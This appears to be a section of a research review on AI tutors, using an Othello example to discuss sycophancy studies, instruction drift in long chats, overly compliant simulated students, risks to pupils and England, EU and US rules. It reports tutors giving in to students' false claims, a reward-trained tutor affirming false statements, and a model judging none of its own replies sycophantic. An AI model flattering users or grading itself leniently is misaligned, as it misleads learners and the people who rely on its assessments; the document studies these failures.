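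A tutor can also withhold help for too long, as LearnLM's supervisors found when it kept asking questions after pupils had lost patience. A good test would penalise both giving away answers and withholding help, because a tutor could avoid the first mistake by never helping anyone.

### Agreeing with a wrong explanation

After losing the corner, the Othello pupil may decide never to play next to a corner again. The tutor explains that this rule is too broad, the pupil replies that their coach taught it, and the tutor says the coach has a point. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

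*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) tests this second reply, using 360 misconceptions from mathematics, four sciences and economics. In each conversation, a student states a misconception, the tutor responds, the student pushes back, and the tutor responds again. Only the tutor's second response is scored. The test varies how sure the student sounds and uses three kinds of pressure. It contains no games, so the Othello lines in the table are invented.

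| Kind of pressure | How it might sound in Othello | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | "My coach says b2 was fine." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't say I got it wrong again." | 18.1% | 8.9% |
| Advanced ideas used out of place | "It was a sacrifice for mobility." | 7.7% | 17.9% |

Both models gave in about 14% of the time overall, but GPT-5.2 gave in most often when the student appealed for sympathy, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the student used technical terms. The Othello line about mobility is particularly awkward because strong players sometimes do give up a corner on purpose, so the tutor has to recognise that the idea is valid but doesn't justify this move.

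The two models also served as the judges. GPT-5.2 marked none of its own replies as sycophantic, while the final labels marked 322 of them. Kasneci and Kasneci read all 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and labeled 520 of them failures. They also checked 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and changed ten from pass to fail. If that sample is typical, the true failure rate is closer to 23% than 14%. But Kasneci and Kasneci both wrote the test and settled the doubtful cases, and a stricter or more lenient reader could get a different rate.

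The researchers consider the objection that softening a correction can be good teaching, since harsh feedback discourages some learners. They agree that a tutor may be warm and cautious, and their test counts a reply as a failure only if the tutor endorses or blurs the misconception after the student has pressed for agreement. This standard seems fair, but the judges' disagreements show that it is hard to apply.

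A tutor's warmth can lead it to affirm false statements. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes a tutor trained with a reward that favoured "That's a good try" over "That's not correct". This tutor affirmed false statements 40 times in about 148,000 words, or about once every 37 replies of 100 words each. Another tutor, SocraticLM, made 83 such errors.

Neither study tested a fix. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend training models to stay kind while correcting the student. In a game, the software can often check the pupil's claim before the tutor writes anything. It can use the rules and an engine to determine whether b2 opened the corner, and tell the model when the claim is false, whatever the coach said. The model could still soften the correction so much that the pupil misses it, so the software might also show the pupil the position after White's reply.

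### Losing track over many turns

A tutor can ask how b2 opened the corner, then praise the same move ten messages later. It can also forget which colour the pupil was playing, or reveal the move it was told to withhold.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, tested whether models keep following a rule as a conversation grows. They gave seven models a rule, checked their replies at five points in the conversation, and separately asked them to recall the rule. Depending on the model, the rule was followed between 62.4% and 100% of the time. In 88.6% of the failures, the model could still repeat the rule it had broken. A developer therefore can't confirm that a tutor is following its instructions by asking it to repeat them.

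Restating the current constraints in a structured form recovered up to 24.4 percentage points. For Othello, the software could add the board, the pupil's colour and the number of questions already asked to every prompt, instead of relying on the model to find them in the chat.

A tutor's earlier replies can also make its later ones worse. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds to the evidence for this by comparing models that see their whole conversation with models that get a verified summary of the current state, over 100 turns of a task with exact answers. It also cites work in which models received a task in pieces over several messages, answered too early and then stuck to that answer. A tutor could make the same mistake about a pupil's motive, deciding after one message that the pupil was greedy for discs and interpreting everything else that way. Dropping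 the tutor's old messages from the prompt may help, but the pupil's messages should stay because they contain the reasoning the tutor is trying to understand.

In *Drift No More?* (2025), models drifted from their original instructions at first and then levelled off, and reminders at the fourth and seventh turns changed the level at which they settled. The study used rewriting tasks and a benchmark of realistic service conversations, not tutoring. A three-question chat about one Othello mistake leaves little time for drift, but the risk is greater when a tutor keeps a pupil's whole term of games in one long conversation.

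### Simulated students who give in too easily

Testing a tutor over many turns requires someone to answer it, and a language model can do this at low cost for as long as the test lasts. *EducationQ* describes a typical test of this kind. One model plays a student and answers exam questions. Another plays the teacher and discusses each question with the student for five rounds. The student then answers the question again, and a third model assesses the teaching.

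Shi and colleagues tested 14 models on 1,498 questions in this way. The best teacher, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, raised the student's score by 11 percentage points. Some larger commercial models did worse, so being able to answer questions did not guarantee being able to teach. Human experts agreed with 78% of the evaluator's judgements. The models date from 2024, so the ranking is now only of historical interest.

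The larger problem is that the 11-point gain is hard to interpret, because the student was another copy of Llama 3.1 and already knew a great deal about the subjects. It may have improved because the teacher corrected a misunderstanding, or because any discussion would have prompted it to work the question out again. On a harder subset of the questions, the Llama student gained 12.6 points with the same teacher, while a weaker student gained only 7.1.

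*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate these explanations. A simulated student might answer 63 to 182 − 125 because it subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column. The student then received one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback explained borrowing, misaligned feedback addressed a different misconception, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. A pupil who really held the misconception should usually change the answer to 57 only after the targeted feedback.

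They measured this with the selective flip score, where each F is the share of students who switched to the right answer:

selective flip score = F(targeted) − ½ × [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

A score near 1 means that only relevant feedback works, and a score near 0 means that any feedback does. These are results for three of the seven models on arithmetic problems:

| Simulated student | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
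|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS, 120 billion parameters | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |

The strongest model corrected itself almost every time, even when the feedback was about something else. Do and colleagues conclude that the models abandon the misconception at the first sign of correction and solve the problem with their own knowledge. Neither prompting the models to check whether the feedback was relevant nor having them explain their wrong answer first helped much.

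A benchmark with simulated pupils like these will make almost any tutor look good. If an Othello tutor asked an irrelevant question about the opposite edge, the pupil might still see that b2 had opened the corner, and the tutor would be credited with repairing a misconception it had never mentioned. A simple safeguard is to include a sham tutor that only ever replies "Not quite, try again", and to credit a real tutor only for what it achieves beyond that. The score assumes that real pupils respond selectively to feedback. Some will agree with a teacher just to end the conversation, but they would probably not go on to find the right answer by themselves, as the models did.

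Simulated students can be improved. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of students who changed their minds only after relevant feedback, which raised one small model's score by 0.56 on arithmetic and 0.25 on a set of real multiple-choice questions. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) instead removed some of a model's knowledge by training it to prefer plausible wrong answers to Python programming questions. Its accuracy fell from around 85% to below 50% when they removed the most knowledge. It recovered part of what it had lost when another model taught it, so it could at least start as a beginner and improve.

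*StudentSim* trained a model on 100,000 records from 100 Lichess players, then adapted it separately to each of 30 others with 1,000 of that player's own records. These simulated players matched the real players' moves more often than GPT-5.4 did. They also switched to the engine's preferred move after 91% of tutoring messages, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The researchers count this as a strength because a tutor can't learn from a student who never responds. But a language model wrote the tutoring messages and the real players never saw them, so it is unknown how often they would have switched. Given Do and colleagues' results, the 91% rate could as easily be a weakness.

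The researchers also used the simulated players to train a chess tutor. Human experts rated its messages higher for accuracy, guidance and personalization than those of a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. These ratings don't measure how well learners play afterwards without the tutor.

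## Surveys, incident reports and rules on harm to pupils and classrooms

A tutor can get every fact about a game right and still do harm that no later test would detect. Suppose it asks the Othello pupil why they played b2, and the pupil types, "because I'm stupid, my dad says so too." Knowing Othello would do little to help the tutor reply without harming the pupil.

Hardly any of the evidence on harm to pupils and classrooms comes from tutors that question learners about their own play. Most of it concerns general chatbots, toys or the software that schools use to monitor pupils. It ranges from recorded incidents to the worries of people who know classrooms well.

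### Confiding in the tutor

Designers have documented pupils treating the characters in learning games as people. The designers of *SciStory* meant Nadia, a beekeeper character, to answer science questions, but pupils asked her how to persuade the mayor and improve their arguments. Dragnić-Cindrić and Humburg explain in *Designing AI-agents to Support Inquiry in Educational Science Games* that pupils expected the constructive feedback a teacher would give. In one screenshot, Nadia tells the player that she is there to help with the argument, "not to discuss my personal life". The designers report no harm to any child. They leave emotional support to the teacher, and their software checks every message before it reaches a character.

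Thorn, a nonprofit that works on children's online safety, and the firm Burson surveyed more than 1,000 people aged 9 to 17. Education Week (2026) reports that most said they use chatbots and some said they ask them for advice on sensitive topics. The survey wasn't about tutors, and it relies on what children were willing to admit.

The first count by Securly, which sells filtering and safety software to schools, covers nearly 1.2 million conversations that pupils in 1,312 American school districts had with AI between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Securly's *1.2 Million Student AI Conversations in 80 Days* (2026), the software blocked or flagged something in 241,519 of them, about one in five, under the districts' own policies, including those on cheating. About one in 50 of all the conversations, or some 24,000, was flagged for violence, cyberbullying or self-harm (Education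 Week, 2026).

Securly profits when schools worry about such figures, and a flag is only a suspicion. If the same rate applied to a questioning tutor, a class of 30 with one chat each a week would produce a red flag about every 12 days. Pupils are likely to confide less when answering a few questions about Othello than when talking to an open chatbot, so the true rate is probably lower. It is unlikely to be zero, because a child asked "Why did you do that?" may talk about more than the move.

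None of these figures measures emotional reliance, where a child returns to the tutor for company. Such reliance has little chance to develop when a tutor only asks three questions after a game, and much more when the tutor has a name, remembers earlier chats and asks about the child's feelings.

### A profile made of play

A game record shows that a pupil gave away a corner, and a transcript shows why. Each reveals fairly little alone, but a term's worth of both could show that a child plays hastily after a loss, gives up when behind and blames luck or a parent. This privacy risk is an inference from what such systems store, not a documented harm.

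*SciStory* logs every pupil's actions and conversations with characters. Its designers are building a dashboard that will show teachers how pupils' arguments change, what their notebooks contain and how much of the story they have explored. The designers run the characters on university-owned servers and handle the data themselves. A school that buys a commercial tutor may find it harder to learn who holds the records, especially if the tutor sends each message to another company's model.

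Software that monitors pupils' writing to protect them also creates a file of sensitive messages that outsiders may read. Gaggle scans pupils' writing for signs of bullying, self-harm or violence, then sends screenshots to human reviewers, who alert the school if the danger looks serious. The Seattle Times and AP's *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that this monitoring carries security risks, and its reporters saw the kind of writing that had set off the alerts.

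The same investigation quotes a school counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who receives three or four alerts a month. In about half of those cases the district contacts the parents immediately, and many families had not known of the problem. The counsellor added that "students find a workaround once they know they are getting flagged". This would be a bigger problem for a questioning tutor than for most software, because the tutor relies on candid answers. A pupil who thinks the teacher will read everything may invent a clever reason for playing b2 instead of admitting to a guess.

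A profile can also be wrong. The two methods for detecting carelessness in *Decimal Point* flagged different errors as careless, and a dashboard that relied on either could wrongly label a child careless.

### Unequal treatment

The evidence on unequal treatment consists mostly of experts' concerns. The European Commission warns in *Education and vocational training*, its guide to the EU's AI law, that badly designed educational AI can violate the right not to be discriminated against and perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

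A questioning tutor would most likely treat pupils unequally because of how it reads their typed answers. A pupil who has recently started learning English might explain the lost corner as "white no have trap before me". This is correct, but a model that looks for detail may judge it a poor explanation and ask a narrower question. The same could happen to a dyslexic pupil who types as little as possible. Both would answer more questions than a fluent classmate who understood no more, and a tutor that adjusts difficulty might then give them easier positions.

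Experiments give only weak and mixed evidence on whether AI widens gaps between groups of students. In the Maryland experiment, estimated losses were larger for students whose parents had not been to college, while Bao and colleagues' board-game trainers narrowed a gender gap. AI can also help pupils whom ordinary lessons serve badly. The Commission's examples include a companion for neurodivergent pupils that reads text aloud, changes the font and suggests breaks.

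An audit for this harm would take little work. Researchers could write one correct explanation of an Othello position in fluent English, in the English of a pupil still learning the language, and with a dyslexic pupil's spelling, then compare the tutor's next questions.

### Less talk among classmates

A pupil who discusses every game with a private tutor may have less reason to discuss it with a friend. So far this too is a worry among experts rather than a measured effect. In September 2025, 19 researchers from 11 countries met in Cambridge to discuss AI and classroom dialogue. McKenna, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025), in *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI could undermine the human interaction that learning depends on. They also mention surveys in which students feared losing "the human element". Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, organised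 the report's text from the participants' notes before people revised it, so the wording is only a rough guide to any one researcher's views.

The workshop produced no measurement of how much pupils talk with and without a private tutor. Maryland's drop in course participation is a poor substitute because it was measured by activity on a website. In one recorded case that points the other way, a question from CoSMoAgent started a discussion between two partners.

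McKenna and colleagues also describe trials of an AI tool that analyses recordings of lessons and shows teachers how their class discussions went, without taking the pupils' place in them. Teachers who used it led richer discussions than teachers who reviewed ordinary video, and their pupils learned more.

Othello suits a similar arrangement because it has two players. The tutor could question both after the game, and the pupil who played White could explain whether they had been waiting for the corner or just noticed it. The tutor's questions would then start a conversation between classmates. Two pupils can share a screen, so this needs no new tool.

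### One teacher, thirty conversations

If 30 pupils each had a conversation of 14 messages, a typical length in the Washington State records, their teacher would have 420 messages to read from a single lesson. Supervisors in the LearnLM trial read every message, but there was about one supervisor for every ten pupils.

Alerts reduce the number of conversations that staff need to read. Securly flagged about 184 conversations per district over some 80 days, and issued about 18 red flags per district. But this software is designed to detect danger and misuse, so it misses bad teaching, which contains no alarming words. In the LearnLM trial, a teacher who saw only safety alerts would not have known that pupils were losing patience.

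*SciStory*'s designers think AI can also answer simple science questions, leaving teachers free to explain harder ideas and help pupils who are upset. This is plausible, but the designers' dashboard isn't finished, so teachers still have only a limited view of those conversations.

### Whether to keep tutors from younger pupils

New York's bill A 9190 would restrict AI in classrooms to ninth grade (about age 14) and above, according to MultiState, which tracks state legislation. The bill makes exceptions for diagnostics and special education, and teachers could still use AI for planning.

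The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a study of generative AI toys in early childhood that focused on children from disadvantaged areas. The toys can misread emotions or respond inappropriately, which may leave a child without comfort from either the toy or an adult. Companies sell them as friends and learning companions, but researchers have barely studied their effect on early development. The researchers recommend caution, regulation and clearer labels.

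The benefits are also less certain for young children. Most trials with results favouring AI tutors involved learners aged about 11 and over, and a seven-year-old who types slowly may get little from a written conversation. Supporters of an age limit can fairly question whether schools should accept unknown risks when the benefits are also unknown.

Opponents reply that a ban would remove good tools along with bad ones. The Learning Agency's *State AI Bills to Watch in 2026* calls classroom bans overreach because they would block even educational software with proper safeguards and a record of improving learning. The Business Council of New York State similarly objected that a different bill, on minors and chatbots, would "effectively ban minors" from essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. The Council represents businesses,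 some of which may sell those tools.

Cost is the better argument against banning AI tutors. Most families can't pay for a human tutor, and AI tutors cost far less, so a ban could leave their children with no tutor at all. Many children already use chatbots, and a classroom rule wouldn't change what they do at home.

This argument depends on how much the tutor teaches. Khanmigo raised scores by about as much as practice on the same site without AI, so a ten-year-old without it would have missed little. Without an Othello tutor, a teacher could still put one lost corner on the board and ask the whole class what changed. The case for an age limit is strongest for open-ended chatbots that act like friends, and much weaker for a tutor that asks three questions about a finished game and then closes.

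### England's product standards

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out product safety standards for England. The Department updated them on 19 January 2026, after discussions in schools with more than 1,000 pupils, and added sections on cognitive development, emotional development, mental health and manipulation. The standards are guidance for suppliers and schools rather than law, but they refer to laws that bind suppliers, such as the UK's data protection rules.

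The section on cognitive development nearly describes a questioning tutor. By default, a product should start with hints or partial steps, ask for the learner's own attempt or explanation, and show a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should also detect when learners let it do their thinking, for example by pressing a button that reveals the answer, and report this to teachers. The chess app's help button closely matches the Department's example.

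The Othello policy sketched earlier may not comply with the standards, because it explains the mistake after three questions even if the pupil has typed "dunno" each time. A supplier could argue that the pupil's move to b2 was itself the attempt the standards require. Withholding the explanation for longer would satisfy a stricter reading, but it would annoy the pupil.

The Department also wants products not to seem like people. They should avoid phrases such as "I think", and names, avatars and characters that suggest a personality, unless a time-limited role play with a clear teaching purpose needs them. They should not prompt pupils to disclose feelings, which would rule out much of what the robot-camp chatbot did, since it asked children how they felt about the show. The guidance is also a problem for the companion that behaves like a curious classmate. A supplier might present it as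 role play, but if it pretended to like b2, it would conflict with a separate rule against misleading users.

Products should not keep asking questions without "a clear pedagogical purpose", or change how they respond when a learner tries to leave. They need time limits that pupils can't bypass but teachers can override. They should also avoid flattery, which is relevant to the tutors that gave in to a wrong explanation. The Othello policy stops when the pupil wants to stop, but it has no time limit.

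The standards are more specific about distress than the Othello policy, which only alerts "the teacher". Under them, a product should look for signs such as talk of self-harm, sudden increases in requests for help or repeated refusal to end a session. It should direct the pupil to human help and alert the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. In *AI used in schools should detect signs of learner distress*, Chantler-Hicks quotes the education secretary, Bridget Phillipson, linking the update to "high profile cases" involving unregulated conversational AI. Those cases are a reason for caution about chatbots in general, but they are not evidence about tutors.

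Monitoring pupils for distress conflicts with protecting their privacy, because a product can't find signs of distress without analysing everything a pupil types. The Department expects suppliers to store as little as possible, to remember only what supports learning or monitoring, and not to train models on pupils' work without permission. Its compromise is to give teachers reports on how personal a pupil's messages are without showing their contents.

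Tim Davies of Connected by Data, the group behind the consultation with pupils, suspects that many tools in schools don't yet meet the standards (*Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, 2026). This is an informed guess, not an audit finding.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses. In education, these include deciding who gets a place, watching for cheating in exams and evaluating what pupils have learned. Evaluation counts as high-risk even when the results are used only to steer the learning process, which seems to include any tutor that judges a pupil's answer and picks the next position.

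Under the Commission's guide, the rule is narrower. A learning assistant is high-risk if teachers use its reports when they decide grades. The guide classes the companion for neurodivergent pupils as not high-risk because it informs teaching but not grades, even though it also creates a personal learning path. On that reading, an Othello tutor that shows the teacher a transcript is probably not high-risk, but it would become so if its end-of-term report counted towards a mark.

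The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for education from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to tutors already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. If a state school counts as a public authority, it could use a tutor bought in 2027 for more than two and a half years before the duties apply.

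Some parts of the Act already apply. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), people must know that they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, and schools may not use AI to infer emotions except for medical or safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A tutor that looks for distress in typed words, as England expects, therefore seems less likely to fall under the ban than one that uses a webcam to detect frustration in a player's face.

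The Act also requires suppliers and schools to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the 2026 amendments clarify that they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission's updated guidelines for teachers cover pupil data and human oversight but are not binding (Digital Watch, *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission*).

### US privacy rules and chatbot laws

The main federal protection is the rule under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which covers children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the rule, amended it in 2025 to require separate parental consent before companies share a child's data with third parties for anything that isn't integral to the service. The law firm Finnegan says that training AI models is not integral and that the maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. A company that runs its Othello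 tutor on another firm's model may be able to treat sending children's messages to that firm as integral, but not the firm's use of them for training.

Parents may never see a request for consent when the data is collected through a school. The FTC had proposed changes for educational technology but did not adopt them, to avoid conflict with possible changes to the federal law on school records. Its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) keeps the existing guidance, under which school districts can consent for parents if companies use the data only for education, K-12 Dive reports. A detailed profile of a child's play could meet that condition if it is used only to teach that child.

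State laws on "companion chatbots" deal with the risk that children treat software as a friend. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by mid-2026, though it names only eleven. All of the laws require chatbots to remind users that they are talking to an AI, and to refer users who mention suicide or self-harm to sources of help.

It is unclear whether state rules on companion chatbots cover a questioning tutor. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* explains that California and Washington define a companion chatbot by what it could do, so a tutor might count even if nobody designed it for companionship. Oregon looks at what the chatbot actually does, such as remembering users between sessions and starting emotional conversations. An Othello tutor that remembers last week's game would meet the first of those conditions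 but not the second.

The laws in California, Oregon and Washington generally exempt chatbots that are features of video games, and Washington also exempts narrow educational tools unless they offer open-ended companionship. The same tutor might therefore be exempt inside a game but covered on a separate website. Washington's law, which takes effect with Oregon's on 1 January 2027, would affect tutor design most. It requires hourly reminders for minors and forbids discouraging breaks or giving "excessive praise", a term it does not define. Oregon bans output that simulates emotional dependence. All three states let people sue, with damages of $1,000 per violation in California and Oregon, so a small company may make its tutor less friendly to reduce the risk of lawsuits.

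US states are adding rules on chatbots and on AI in schools. California enacted 13 more bills on children's online safety in September 2026, one of which limits teenagers' interactions with chatbots, according to MLex's *Calif. restricts chatbots, bans teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) lists laws on AI in schools passed by Idaho, Utah and Virginia. FutureEd's *Legislative Tracker* (2026) found 71 bills on AI in classroom teaching across 27 states by June.

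### Harms the rules miss

The rules overlap most on chatbots that pose as people and least on what happens between pupils.

| Harm | England's standards | EU AI Act | COPPA and state chatbot laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating the tutor as a person | Detailed limits on characters and personal questions | Users must know it is an AI | Reminders and limits, with exemptions for games and some educational tools |
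| Detailed profile of a child | Minimal storage, but constant monitoring | Left mainly to data protection law | Parental consent under 13, which a school can give instead |
| Unequal treatment | Testing with a diverse range of users | Duties for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No specific protection |
| Less talk among classmates | Suggested reminder to ask a classmate or teacher | No specific protection | No specific protection |
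| Too many conversations to follow | Usage reports and safeguarding alerts | Human oversight for high-risk systems from December 2027 | No specific protection |

Even England's reports omit much of the teaching. A teacher could learn from one that a pupil spent 12 minutes with the tutor, asked for the answer twice and mentioned nothing personal, but not that the tutor had agreed that "never play beside a corner" was a good rule.
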